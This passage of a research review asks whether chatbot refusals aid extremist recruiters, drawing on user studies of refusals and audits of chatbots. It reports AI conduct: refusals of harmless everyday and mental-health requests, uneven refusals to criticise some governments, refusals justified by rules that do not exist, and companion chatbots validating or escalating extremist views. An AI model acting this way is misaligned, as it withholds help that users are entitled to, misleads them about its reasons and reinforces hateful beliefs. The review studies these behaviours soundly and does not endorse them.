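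The people in these studies had already joined a group or a fringe network. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) looks at public attention instead, and reports that bans made influencers less prominent across the internet as a whole. A ban can therefore make it harder for a movement to reach new people while changing little for its existing followers.

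According to VOX-Pol, a research network on online extremism, a report with four case studies found that cutting off extremist websites reduced their popularity most when it came without warning. This seems to contradict the Instagram study, but Instagram's users could install a VPN in minutes, while the organisers of an extremist site need time to build a replacement. The moderators of The_Donald had set up a replacement site months before Reddit restricted the forum.

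### Whether people who feel censored become more extreme

On 8 January 2021, two days after the attack on the US Capitol, Twitter suspended Donald Trump and about 70,000 associated accounts. *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* (Buntain and Snegovaya, 2025) examined how other users reacted.

The researchers had surveyed American Twitter users around the 2020 election and collected their tweets from 2020 and 2021. They estimated each user's political position each day from the news sites the user linked to. They then matched 762 of these users with Reddit accounts that had shared similar news during 2020. People on both sites had lived through the same election and attack, but Reddit had not carried out a comparable mass ban.

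After the suspensions, the news people shared on Twitter became more partisan, by roughly the distance between *The Washington Post* and the more left-wing *HuffPost*. Within a few weeks it had returned to its earlier level, and it kept moving towards the centre. The matched Reddit accounts became less extreme immediately. The brief rise on Twitter resembles the one Thomas and Wahedi found, although here it occurred across the sample, not only among people close to the banned accounts.

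Buntain and Snegovaya warn that their results are not explicitly causal. The results also do not isolate the effect of feeling censored, because the survey took place before the suspensions and most participants were onlookers, some of whom may have approved of the bans. Sharing a partisan article in the week after an attack on Congress may also reflect the news more than the person who shared it.

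The main analysis also covers only people who stayed on Twitter, so it could miss anyone who left in anger and became more extreme elsewhere. Of the 1,778 accounts whose tweets the researchers had collected, 443 were no longer active when they checked in April 2022, and these were more likely to belong to conservatives. However, only 16 of the accounts they tracked had shared links to fringe sites before the suspensions, and 23 did afterwards.

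People with extreme views may also be more likely to break a platform's rules and to see the penalty as censorship. A survey could then find that people who feel censored are more extreme, even if feeling censored changed nobody's views. Testing whether it does change views would require restricting people at random, which a chatbot company could do more easily than a social network.

### How far a refusal resembles a ban

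A ban removes a speaker or a meeting place, sometimes for thousands of people at once, whereas a chatbot's refusal withholds one reply in a private conversation. The user can still use that chatbot, other chatbots and search engines.

Facebook's removals seem to have helped the wider audience mainly by separating it from the organisers. When a chatbot refuses to answer the boy, the man on the gaming server can still talk to him, and the boy loses a source that might have contradicted the man. The success of the removals is therefore a reason for the gaming company to ban the man rather than for the chatbot to refuse the boy's question.

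Some of the harms of bans don't carry over to refusals either. A refusal doesn't close a community and send its members together to a less moderated site. Other people usually don't see it unless the user shares a screenshot. Closing a user's account, as OpenAI did before the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, is more like a ban, but even that user can open another chatbot.

The gateway effect could apply to chatbots. Chinese users got past the firewall to keep sharing photographs and then came across political content. Similarly, a teenager might switch to an "uncensored" chatbot because a mainstream one would not write a violent scene for a story, and later ask it about the Holocaust. If so, refusing harmless creative requests could do more to expose people to extremist claims than refusing the occasional question about who controls the media. This is speculation, because none of these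 studies followed people from one chatbot to another. The effect should be weaker where users can easily find another mainstream chatbot that will help.

The difference between casual and committed people probably carries over to chatbot refusals. Many casual users who get a refusal will lose interest, as most of the Beijing students did with foreign news, while a committed believer may treat it as a provocation. The boy is between these groups because he has little attachment to the movement but talks every day to someone who belongs to it.

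His reaction might also fade within weeks, as the backlash on Facebook did. If so, an experiment that measures trust a minute after a refusal could exaggerate the lasting effect. But a brief reaction may be enough for the man, who can reply to the screenshot that evening.

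## User studies of chatbot refusals

Several research teams have asked people how they react when a chatbot refuses to help them. Participants rated replies to everyday questions or talked about using chatbots for mental-health support. None of the teams set out to study people in contact with extremists. The studies show fairly clearly which refusals people dislike, but provide little evidence on whether a refusal makes anyone trust another person more.

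### Ratings of five kinds of reply

The most detailed ratings come from Zheng and colleagues, who recruited 480 US adults online. Each participant used four chatbots, which dealt with dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. With each chatbot, the participant chose two topics and read a prepared question on each, along with a motive to imagine having. For "How do vaccines work?", the motive was either harmless (research for a medical student's assignment) or harmful (writing a speech that falsely called vaccines ineffective and dangerous).

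OpenAI's GPT-4o had written all the replies in advance. Some participants saw the chatbots fully answer every harmless request but none of the harmful ones, while others saw the reverse. Everyone saw one blunt refusal, one explained refusal, one redirection and one partial compliance. They rated every reply from 1 to 7 on several scales, producing 3,840 sets of ratings. The table gives the average rating for a full answer, then the difference in points for each other kind of reply.

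| Rating | Full answer | Partial compliance | Redirection | Explained refusal | Blunt refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 5.38 | −1.42 | −2.79 | −3.08 | −3.68 |
| Satisfaction | 5.52 | −1.41 | −2.74 | −2.68 | −3.45 |
| Willingness to use again | 5.49 | −1.21 | −2.25 | −2.19 | −2.98 |
| Ethical appropriateness | 5.96 | −0.62 | −1.71 | −1.45 | −2.36 |
| Transparency | 5.35 | −0.94 | −1.77 | −1.10 | −2.63 |
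| Frustration | 2.30 | +1.11 | +2.27 | +2.31 | +2.85 |
| Disturbance | 1.88 | +0.26 | +1.10 | +1.20 | +1.58 |

These are large differences on a seven-point scale, but many of the refusals must have seemed absurd because the questions were so ordinary. One was about the benefits of a balanced diet. People may be more forgiving when they know that a subject is sensitive. If the boy in the invented example doesn't know that "Who controls the media?" is a sensitive question, the refusal could seem just as absurd to him.

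The transparency rating comes closest to measuring suspicion of concealment, because participants rated how open the chatbot seemed about what it chose to disclose. Blunt refusals lowered perceived transparency and increased frustration. Giving a reason reversed more than half of the drop in transparency but less than a fifth of the rise in frustration.

Participants rated partial compliance about as transparent as an explained refusal, probably because they did not notice the chatbot was withholding something. Someone watching for evasion might rate partial compliance much lower.

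### How much the user's motive mattered

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the user's motive had almost no effect on these ratings. In their analysis, the ratings depended on whether the reply matched the participant's view of how much the chatbot should share. On a scale where 1 is a perfect explanation, this match had an effect size of 0.73 for satisfaction, while the motive had an effect size of zero. But participants rated the match and their satisfaction in the same survey, seconds apart, so someone who disliked a reply would probably have given it low marks for both.

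A second analysis by the same researchers allows a more direct comparison, because its terms can be added to give the average rating for each motive and kind of reply. People reacted more strongly to a blunt refusal when their imagined purpose was harmless. In that case, a refusal lowered ethical appropriateness by 3.05 points and raised frustration by 3.27 points compared with a full answer. When the purpose was harmful, it lowered ethical appropriateness by 1.66 points and raised frustration by 2.43 points.

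The researchers drew the opposite conclusion from this analysis, that users with harmful motives react worse. They relied on individual terms, one of which recorded whether the chatbot had treated the request correctly. In this experiment, the user's motive and the chatbot's reply together determine whether it did, so the individual terms are unreliable, though their sums are still reliable.

These findings all come from role-play, and the researchers could not check whether participants stayed in character. The pattern is still relevant to the boy, who would presumably see his own question as harmless.

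The study also suggests why chatbots give replies that users dislike. Zheng and colleagues tested five reward models (programs that score replies during training in place of human judges) and used GPT-4o as a judge. These often ranked partial compliance last, and several ranked the blunt refusal first when the motive was harmful.

### Refusals that imply bad intent

Earlier work had found that people dislike bare refusals. In *As an AI language model, I cannot*, Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) compared four styles of denial: baseline, factual, diverting and opinionated. One of their two studies covered requests beyond the model's technical abilities, and the other covered requests restricted by social policies. Participants found the baseline style, a brief denial with no reason, the most frustrating and the least useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting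 style.

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), which reviews this research, likewise reports that users generally prefer refusals with explanations and alternatives. But an explanation can also sound like an accusation. If the boy reads that his question often leads to claims that demean a religious group, he may conclude that the chatbot thinks he is a bigot.

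Li and colleagues base their taxonomy of refusals on pragmatics, the study of how people use language in social situations. A refusal threatens "face", the self-image that people want others to respect. People often soften their refusals with an apology, a hedge or a long preamble. They also assign blame through the reason they give. Speakers who cite inability blame themselves, those who cite a rule blame an outside authority, and those who object on moral grounds blame the person who asked.

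By this reasoning, most of the refusals that Li and colleagues collected blamed the user, since 70% gave an ethical reason. None softened the refusal with a hedge, and among OpenAI and Anthropic models the share with an apology fell from over 90% for models released in early 2024 to between 0% and 4% by early 2026. More often, the refusals offered help with something else (55% on average) or provided other information (39%).

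Even a sympathetic refusal can imply something bad about the user. When asked how to injure someone with a knife, Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused and recommended a mental health professional for anyone having thoughts of harming others. That reply was reasonable, but a similar suggestion would insult a boy who had asked about newspapers.

Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, also studied the language of refusals and found that they tend to become more morally charged after a contrite opening. Neither text analysis shows how users respond. Li and colleagues used harmful requests, which may justify some disapproval, whereas a chatbot has much less reason to disapprove of an ideological question asked in good faith.

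### Refusals in mental-health conversations

Some people feel accused when a chatbot refuses their request. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people in the United States who use chatbots for mental-health support, along with 21 mental-health professionals. They then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Only 13 of the surveyed users had been refused by a chatbot while seeking support.

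Users and professionals both rated the refusals they read about as close to neutral on average. On a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), users' ratings averaged 3.64 and professionals' averaged 4.07. Across both groups, people expected the long-term effects (4.07) to be better than the short-term effects (3.49).

The interviews are more revealing. Tang and colleagues describe a refusal as one event in a longer search for help, with five phases:

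1. The user forms expectations of the chatbot, partly from friends and the news.
2. Something the user writes triggers a refusal.
3. The user interprets the wording of the refusal.
4. The chatbot recommends other help, such as a crisis line.
5. The user accepts the refusal, gives up or looks elsewhere.

In the second phase, users often felt that the chatbot had misjudged them. One man told the chatbot that alcohol made him more tired as he got older, and it replied that it could not give medical advice. He then wondered what the company would do with his information. A woman who used ChatGPT as a spiritual guide asked about a prayer and was told "I can't break curses for you." She found such replies insulting and blamed Western assumptions built into the system.

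She also called blunt refusals "corporate" and linked them to a wider carelessness among institutions. An extremist recruiter would want a similar reaction, but no recruiter prompted hers, and she did not accuse anyone of hiding the truth.

Another user's view of soft refusals differed from that of the raters in the study by Zheng and colleagues. She said soft refusals seemed gentler to newcomers, but regular users learn to recognise the stock phrases and come to see them as "camouflage". She preferred a blunt refusal because she could at least tell what was happening. This is one person's opinion, but it points to a weakness in the ratings, since participants saw partial compliance only once and had no chance to learn to recognise it.

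Some users suggested that the chatbot check what they meant before refusing. One liked a message from the companion chatbot Replika, which said it was still learning how to talk about the subject, because this put the fault on the system. That message could backfire when the question is ideological. For example, a boy who asks who owns newspapers may not believe the chatbot is still learning about the subject if he has heard that the company censors it.

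Not everyone stayed angry. One man said he had felt furious and sad, as if he were losing a friend, but later decided that ChatGPT had been right to tell him to seek help. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre, and a refusal is easier to accept when good help is nearby. The boy's nearest source of help may be the man on the gaming server.

One of the professionals thought that a person who already felt hopeless would take a refusal to mean that "even the AI doesn't want to help me." As in the account of recruitment, the refusal would seem to confirm what the person already believed. But this was a prediction about clients, and the belief was about the person's own worth, not about a speaker who had made a forecast.

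### What may apply to a recruiter's target

The feeling of being misjudged could plausibly carry over, because it depends on the gap between what a person meant and how the chatbot responded. The suspicion of surveillance could too. A recruiter who hears that the boy feels watched can agree and suggest talking somewhere more private.

The boy is less likely to feel the same sense of betrayal. The users who felt it had treated the chatbot as a friend or ally and expected it to help. The boy already has a friend in the man, who has told him to expect a refusal, so he may feel no loss when it comes.

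The interviews are also weak evidence of how common these reactions are. The participants volunteered, perhaps because a refusal had upset them. Tang and colleagues took their example refusals mainly from news reports and Reddit posts, where people tend to describe bad experiences. No interviewee is quoted as saying that a chatbot's refusal made them trust a particular person more.

### Perceived bias and other sources

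An experiment on perceived bias comes closer than the refusal studies to the situation in which a recruiter warns that a chatbot isn't neutral. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), people who held a misconception talked with a chatbot, and the experiment included two treatments about the chatbot's political bias, one stronger than the other. Participants who received the stronger treatment rated the chatbot 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive. They were also less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions (0.20) and trusted AI chatbots slightly less in general (0.10).

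These effects are small to modest, but they came from survey treatments, and a friend who repeats the message for weeks might have more influence. Like Banas and Miller's results, they are more relevant to the recruiter's fallback prediction than to his prediction of a refusal. They are also effects on trust in AI, not on trust in whoever alleged the bias.

Some people are more likely to perceive bias even without such treatment. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), a study of a voting-advice chatbot, found that the odds of perceiving bias rose by 32% for each step to the right on its political scale. The result does not show whether people on the right were oversensitive or had noticed a real slant. Either way, researchers running an experiment on refusals would need to record participants' political views before it began.

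There is even less evidence on where people go after a refusal. The woman who used ChatGPT as a spiritual guide turned to Google's Gemini, which she said could at least guide her somehow. Her case alone is not enough to estimate how many others would try another mainstream chatbot, go to Gab's Arya or return to the friend who warned them.

### Why frustration is a poor substitute

Researchers have mostly measured frustration, usefulness and willingness to use the chatbot again. Frustration may be a poor guide to how much a refusal helps an extremist recruiter, because the two could move in opposite directions. A boy who wanted help with his homework may be very annoyed by "I can't help with that", but no recruiter had told him to expect it. If a recruiter has warned a boy that the chatbot will refuse, the boy may be delighted to catch the company doing what the recruiter predicted. He would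 score low on frustration and might still trust the recruiter more.

Willingness to use the chatbot again is more plausibly linked to recruitment. If the boy stops asking chatbots about the news, he has one fewer source that might contradict the man. But he could also ask a teacher or a librarian, so a low score on this measure is not evidence that the man has gained influence.

The ratings are still useful for a developer who has already decided to withhold something and wants to annoy people less. They do not show whether the developer should refuse an ideological question, or whether replacing a blunt refusal with a vague reply would reduce the recruiter's advantage or just make it harder to see.

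### The missing experiment

None of the studies described here combines an advance warning with a refusal. An experiment that did so could have six groups, with or without a warning, and with a blunt refusal, an explained refusal or a substantive answer. It might run as follows:

1. Participants chat for a week with a person who works for the researchers. The person is friendly and talks about ordinary subjects.
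2. The person makes a false but fairly harmless claim, for example that supermarkets secretly agree on the size of cereal packets, and suggests asking a chatbot about it.
3. For a random half of the participants, the person adds that the chatbot will refuse to answer because companies want to hide the truth.
4. Participants rate their trust in the person, hidden among questions about other things.
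5. They ask a chatbot that the researchers control, and it gives one of the three replies at random.
6. They rate their trust in the person again straight away, and once more several weeks later.

The rating in the fourth step comes after the warning, so it separates the effect of the chatbot's reply from any doubt or respect that the warning itself caused. The effect of the warning is calculated from the average change in trust after the chatbot's reply. It is the difference in that change between refusal and answer among warned participants, minus the same difference among unwarned participants.

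Suppose, with invented numbers on a seven-point scale, that trust among warned participants rises by 0.3 after a refusal and falls by 0.4 after an answer. Among unwarned participants, it does not change after a refusal and falls by 0.2 after an answer. The difference between a refusal and an answer is then 0.7 for warned participants and 0.2 for unwarned ones, so the effect of the warning is 0.5. Of this, 0.3 comes from the prediction coming true after a refusal, and 0.2 comes from an answer proving the warned participants' friend wrong. Researchers should report the two parts separately. An extra group could also hear the fallback prediction, to test whether it keeps a good answer from discrediting the friend.

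Measuring trust takes more than one question. Participants could say how much they trust the person on supermarkets, chatbots and an unrelated subject such as immigration statistics. If only trust on chatbots rose, the refusal would have helped the recruiter much less than the account suggests. To measure trust without mentioning it, researchers could also ask participants to estimate some quantity, show them the person's estimate and see how far they revise their own towards it.

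The experiment should also record belief in the claim, suspicion of concealment and reactance. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) studied reactance to chatbots' comments on choices such as a salty meal, and researchers could adapt its measures. After the reply, participants could choose between a search engine, a second chatbot and another talk with the person. Their choices would provide some of the missing evidence about where people go next.

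A study could usefully test two versions of the explained refusal, one citing the company's rules, as the recruiter predicted, and one citing the harm that the claim might cause. If citing the rules raised trust in the recruiter more than a blunt refusal did, advice to "always give a reason" would be too simple.

Such an experiment would need about 784 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a warning effect of 0.2 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level. If trust before the reply correlated at 0.7 with trust afterwards, adjusting for the earlier rating would cut this to about 400 per group, or 2,400 in all. If a quarter of participants dropped out before the final survey, researchers would need to start with 3,200. Detecting an effect half as large would require four times as many people.

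Ethics would limit how closely the experiment could resemble recruitment. Researchers should not spend weeks persuading fifteen-year-olds that Jews control the media to test whether a refusal strengthens that belief. They could use adults and harmless claims, and explain the deception afterwards. A week of friendly chat with a stranger is also a weak imitation of a recruiter's friendship, so finding no effect would not rule out an effect on a lonely teenager. An effect on trust that lasted several weeks, even under these mild conditions, would be much stronger evidence for the account than any frustration score.

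## Audits of how deployed chatbots answer extremist and conspiratorial questions

A chatbot's refusal can help a recruiter only if the recruiter's target receives one. Researchers have posed as users to test how likely chatbots are to refuse. Their results suggest that mainstream chatbots now argue with loaded questions, or accept the premise, more often than they refuse to answer.

### The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's tests

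The Institute carried out the most detailed audit, with funding from Britain's AI Security Institute. Dukić and colleagues tested six general-purpose chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Meta AI), three companions designed for friendship or intimacy (Character.ai, Replika and Nomi), and Gab's Arya. They set up each companion as a loyal, edgy, judgement-free friend who was unafraid to speak the truth, which may itself have invited agreement.

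The conversations covered antisemitism, misogyny and anti-migrant hate. In each, an analyst played a user in one of three phases:

1. Priming: the user is curious or aggrieved but does not yet hold extremist views.
2. Reinforcement: the user already holds them strongly.
3. Behavioural escalation: the user wants to act on them.

Two analysts worked separately, so each chatbot had 18 conversations, or 180 in all. Each conversation had ten prompts, for a total of about 1,800 replies. Every conversation opened with two fixed questions. In the antisemitic priming conversation, the user asked why Jews in his country did nothing to stop "the genocide in Gaza", then suggested that they were all partly responsible. After these openings, the analysts followed a loose script and pressed harder wherever a chatbot accepted a harmful idea or contradicted itself.

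Both analysts sorted every reply by its main type and scored its risk from 1 (none) to 5 (critical). The table leaves out one conversation that Gemini ended.

| Main type of reply | What it does | Replies | Share | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active intervention with resources | Refutes the claim and gives detailed guidance or sources of support | 662 | 36.8% | 1.2 |
| Active intervention | Refutes the claim or sets a boundary, without the detail | 239 | 13.3% | 1.4 |
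| Rebuttal | Gives counterarguments or several views without taking a side | 242 | 13.5% | 1.8 |
| Deflection | Avoids the question, stays vague or changes the subject | 109 | 6.1% | 1.9 |
| Disengagement | Refuses to discuss the topic further | 34 | 1.9% | 1.6 |
| Uncritical validation | Accepts the user's framing without challenging it | 349 | 19.4% | 2.6 |
| Active encouragement or escalation | Strengthens the extremist framing or urges further action | 163 | 9.1% | 4.2 |

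A blunt refusal such as "I can't help with that" would normally count as disengagement. An explained refusal is harder to classify because the analysts counted setting a boundary as intervention. The 34 disengagements may therefore understate how often the chatbots declined to answer.

Even with deflections included, the systems avoided the subject in only 143 replies, or 7.9%, by the study's counts, although its text gives 11%. Deflection and disengagement made up 36% of Meta AI's replies and 27.9% of Replika's. If those percentages use the same counts, the two systems produced about 115 of the 143. The other seven mainstream systems avoided the subject in about 2% of their replies, and Arya never did.

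Some of the evasive replies would have been hard for a recruiter to predict. When an analyst suggested that Jews who were silent about the war in Gaza were complicit in crimes, Replika thanked the analyst for a pair of jeans and added, "I feel so cute in them!" A boy might find this reply funny, or think the chatbot was broken, before he found it sinister.

The priming phase is the closest to the boy's situation in the invented example. In that phase, mainstream systems intervened in 288 replies, uncritically validated the user in 136 and deflected or disengaged in 48. Uncritical validation was thus nearly three times as common as deflection or disengagement. However, the boy's question is milder than the analysts' opening questions and might have drawn a plain factual answer.

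Responses also varied somewhat by subject. Mainstream systems intervened in 60.7% of replies about antisemitism, compared with 56.2% on migration and 49% on misogyny. They also disengaged most often on antisemitism, in 20 of 540 replies. A recruiter who predicts a refusal is slightly more likely to be right with an antisemitic question than with the other two subjects, but is still unlikely to be right.

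### Differences between chatbots

The choice of chatbot mattered far more than the subject or phase. In the next table, a higher-risk reply is one that scored 4 or 5. Each system gave about 180 replies.

| System | Average risk | Higher-risk replies | Most common type of reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.1 | 0 | Intervention with resources (75%) |
| Grok | 1.3 | 2 | Intervention with resources (75.6%) |
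| ChatGPT | 1.4 | 0 | Intervention with resources (71.7%) |
| DeepSeek | 1.4 | 2 | Intervention with resources (61.7%) |
| Character.ai | 1.6 | 5 | Intervention (45%) |
| Meta AI | 1.8 | 3 | Deflection (21.7%) |
| Gemini | 1.9 | 14 | Intervention with resources (51.1%) |
| Nomi | 2.2 | 22 | Uncritical validation (48.9%) |
| Replika | 2.2 | 6 | Uncritical validation (42.5%) |
| Arya | 4.2 | 162 | Encouragement or escalation (75.6%) |

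Meta AI and Replika avoided the subject most, but neither was among the safest systems by this measure. Claude, Grok and ChatGPT scored best, and they usually answered at length. Interventions with resources averaged 441 words, which a fifteen-year-old might not finish. Replies from companion chatbots averaged 61 words.

Average scores hide some mixed messages. Gemini intervened with resources in about half its replies but uncritically validated the user in 23.9%. Across all systems, 40 replies that mainly intervened with resources also contained some uncritical validation. A boy looking for support could quote the validating sentence and leave out the rest.

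Arya escalated in 96.7% of its replies in the priming phase, more than in either later phase. It often introduced conspiracy theories that the user had not mentioned. Dukić and colleagues suggest that the later prompts were so extreme that they left less room to escalate. Arya advised against violence and stressed legal methods, so a filter that checked only for incitement would miss most of the harm. Its app became available in Apple's and Google's app stores in February 2026, although both companies had banned Gab's social media app in 2017.

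### Longer conversations

The average risk of mainstream systems' replies rose from 1.6 on the first turn to 2.1 on the tenth. Claude's average did not change and Grok's rose by 0.1, while Replika's rose by 0.8 and Nomi's by 1.5. In some conversations, Nomi rejected an extremist claim early on but had adopted it by the end.

The rise may occur because a chatbot's early caution has less influence as the conversation grows, or because training for agreeable replies makes it give in to a persistent user. The test itself may also explain some of the rise, because the analysts deliberately pressed chatbots that had begun to accept harmful ideas. Giving every system the same ten prompts in a fixed order would help separate these causes.

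The rise still matters for the account of recruitment because a target who gets a refusal can keep asking, and the recruiter can suggest what to type next.

### Whether disengaging reduces risk

Dukić and colleagues argue that disengagement may look safe to AI companies but "does not reduce the risk of harm". Their own scores only partly support this claim. Disengagement averaged 1.6, worse than the two kinds of intervention but better than rebuttal, deflection and uncritical validation.

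Whether a refusal reduces risk therefore depends on what the chatbot would otherwise have written. ChatGPT usually gave a detailed correction, so replacing its answers with refusals would probably make them worse on this scale. Nomi validated the user in almost half its replies, and replacing those with refusals would lower their risk by a full point, based on the study's averages.

The scale's criteria also partly determine the comparison. A reply that explicitly rejects harmful premises meets the criteria for a 1, while one with only generic or surface-level boundaries meets those for a 2, which the scale describes as having "limited protective value". "I can't help with that" rejects no premise, so it could easily score 2 whatever its effect on a reader. The same analysts assigned both the reply type and the score, so any doubts they had about refusals could have affected both.

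The small gap between disengagement and rebuttal may be due to chance, since there were only 34 disengagements. Several of the 34 may also have come from the same conversation, which would weaken the evidence further.

Mainstream systems followed 38% of disengagements with uncritical validation on the next turn, compared with 24% of interventions that included resources. If a chatbot refuses to discuss who controls the media and then agrees with a boy when he asks again, he might think he has forced an admission. That could help an extremist recruiter more than a refusal alone.

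But 38% of 34 is at most 13 cases, and refusing may not have caused the change. Replika often avoided questions and often validated users, so the sequence may partly reflect which systems refused. A researcher could test this by taking conversations identical up to that point, inserting a refusal in half and an intervention in the rest, and comparing the next replies.

The larger limitation is that the analysts only simulated users. A blunt refusal would get the same score whether or not a recruiter had predicted it, so the scores cannot confirm or rule out the effect the account describes.

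### The Tumbler Ridge case

Dukić and colleagues cite the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, to support their claim. Months earlier, OpenAI had blocked the perpetrator's ChatGPT account after flagging it for furthering violent activities, but had not told the police. Dukić and colleagues point out that the ban left the perpetrator free to use other chatbots and included no intervention that might have dissuaded them.

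This is a single case, and nobody can know whether a longer conversation with ChatGPT would have calmed the person, changed nothing or helped with planning. The case also combines two decisions, blocking the account and not contacting the police, and a report to the police might have mattered more than anything a chatbot wrote.

It is also a poor guide to how a chatbot should answer the boy, because OpenAI had flagged the account for violence, while the boy asked a question about the world. The risk of helping someone carry out an attack is a good reason to refuse operational requests, even if a recruiter has predicted the refusal. Tech Against Terrorism, which works with technology companies to counter terrorists' use of their services, released a benchmark for this kind of misuse in 2026.

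### Conspiracy questions in the Queensland audit

In *Just Asking Questions*, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) at Queensland University of Technology tested how chatbots respond to a "casually curious" user who might have seen a politician repeat a rumour. In November 2024 they asked seven systems about nine conspiracy theories, from the assassination of John F. Kennedy to a claim that Democrats controlled a hurricane. The systems were two versions each of ChatGPT and Grok, plus Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

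Most systems described the theory, called it a conspiracy theory and countered it with facts. The exception was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which answered 36 of the questions with one of three similar stock replies, such as "I can't help with that right now", followed by a warning that it could make mistakes on elections and politics and a suggestion to try Google Search. The researchers double-coded 63 replies, roughly a tenth of their data, which implies that each system was asked about 90 questions and that Gemini avoided about two in five of them.

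That reply begins almost exactly as the man on the gaming server predicted. It includes an innocent reason and a place to look, but a boy who already distrusts technology companies may not be reassured when Google's chatbot sends him to Google's search engine.

The audit describes more precisely the responses that a news report, discussed earlier, called "firm refusals." Chatbots regularly answered questions about the Great Replacement with factual counterstatements, often adding explicit disapproval and less often verified sources. One such question, which suggested that Jewish elites wanted white people to die out, drew particularly high levels of disapproval. Most chatbots therefore told the user that the idea was false and offensive rather than declining to discuss it. However, the two coders agreed less on disapproval than on any other category.

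The chatbots treated Kennedy's assassination very differently, staying largely non-committal, offering several possible culprits and encouraging further investigation. FitzGerald and colleagues attribute this partly to real open questions about the case. They also worry that a seemingly harmless theory may lead people to believe other conspiracy theories.

A recruiter could exploit this contrast by asking why a chatbot will speculate about the CIA killing a president but scolds anyone who asks about Jews. The researchers suspect that companies work hardest to prevent replies that would look racist, which is plausible. That motive is partly commercial, but the explanation does not require the antisemitic theory to be true.

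FitzGerald and colleagues think bluntly shutting down a line of questioning "may be nearly as damaging" as endorsing a conspiracy theory, and that a more empathetic reply may work better. They cite Nyhan and Reifler's research on the backfire effect, which they call well established in one passage and disputed in another. That research is weak support for a claim about refusals because it tested corrections, and larger studies have rarely found the effect. The claim may still be right, but the audit did not measure users' reactions.

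The researchers also doubt that companies can solve the problem by listing more topics for chatbots to push back on forcefully, since new theories appear faster than anyone can list them. They would prefer chatbots to recognise conspiratorial ways of asking and firmly counter them. This is in tension with their call for empathy, although a reply can be firm about a claim and kind to the person asking.

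Each question in the audit stood alone, so the results could not show what happened when a user persisted.

### Refusals to criticise governments

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) provides the best evidence that chatbots refuse unevenly on political subjects. The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content moderation decisions, tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in March 2026.

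The Board chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each place, it picked four targets: a named leader, a high office, a governing institution or party, and the government in general. It then gave ten models seven requests about each target, five times each. Of the 14,000 attempts, 13,524 produced a reply.

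Two of the seven requests asked for critical material: a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. The models refused 34% of these for the restrictive places and 14% for the permissive ones. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that, in the study, Claude wrote a pamphlet criticising Donald Trump or King Charles III but declined to write one criticising Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader.

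Models refused to give opinions about governments at similar rates for both groups, so the gap did not appear in every kind of request. When they did give an opinion, they were more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive places, often because of the danger to protesters. This advice would be sensible for someone in Riyadh, but the requests came from an Australian internet address.

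The chatbots' explanations for refusing could be misleading. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's laws against insulting the monarchy, although nobody had asked it from Thailand. Other models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders, then criticised Trump or King Charles when asked. The Oversight Board found no sign that such rules existed, and it warns that a model's account of its own behaviour is not reliable evidence of what caused it. A user who catches a chatbot citing a false rule has some reason to distrust its later explanations.

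The 34% and 14% don't measure how often chatbots refuse in ordinary use. The Board accessed the models through developer APIs and turned off the cloud providers' extra filters. It also counted evasive answers as refusals, so a limerick that contained no criticism counted as a refusal. Ten places are a small sample, and they differ in many ways besides their speech laws.

The cause of the gap is also unknown. Suzor, a Board member, writes in *An Export We Don't Want* that the clear implication is that models "are somehow reflecting" repressive countries' speech restrictions. In its report, the Board lists biased training data, later training of the models and deliberate restrictions as possible causes, but does not choose between them.

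Training data may partly explain chatbots' answers. Fortune (2026) describes a study in *Nature* which found that Chinese state-controlled media gets into the data and can influence how models answer questions about China. In an example from the study reported by ABC News, ChatGPT said in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, but in Chinese it said that this depended on the definition. The researchers found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots.

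### What uneven refusals support

The Board's results partly support the general charge that chatbots censor political speech. Chatbots refuse to criticise some powerful people more often than others, and some of the reasons they give are false. If a teacher told the boy that chatbots never do this, the recruiter could prove the teacher wrong.

The argument made by the man on the gaming server depends on a much more specific claim, that companies hide Jewish control of the media, and nothing in the study supports it. The governments that benefited were in countries with harsh speech laws. The models refused to write flyers and limericks, which doesn't show whether they would withhold facts about who owns a newspaper.

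The general charge that chatbots systematically suppress political material lends little support to the man's version of it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the boy gives the general charge a 20% probability and the man's version a thousandth of that, or 0.02%. If the Board's study persuades him to raise the general charge to 60% but doesn't identify who is responsible, the man's version triples in proportion to 0.06%, which is still extremely unlikely.

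The man will try to make the two claims seem like one. He can show the boy a genuine news report about censorship, then continue with his own theory as if the report had confirmed it. The report contains nothing about newspaper owners, but the boy would need to ask about them to notice this.

### Refusal rates over time

Chatbots' refusal rates vary so much with the request that a single overall rate would mean little. The table compares results from several audits, which also define refusal differently.

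| Audit | Request | Refused or avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Noels and colleagues | "Tell me about" a named political figure | 3.3% |
| Dukić and colleagues | Conversations built on hateful premises | 7.9% |
| Oversight Board, permissive places | Critical flyers and limericks | 14% |
| Oversight Board, restrictive places | The same | 34% |
| Yadav and colleagues, GPT-4o only | Explicitly worded, politically sensitive prompts | 37.4% |

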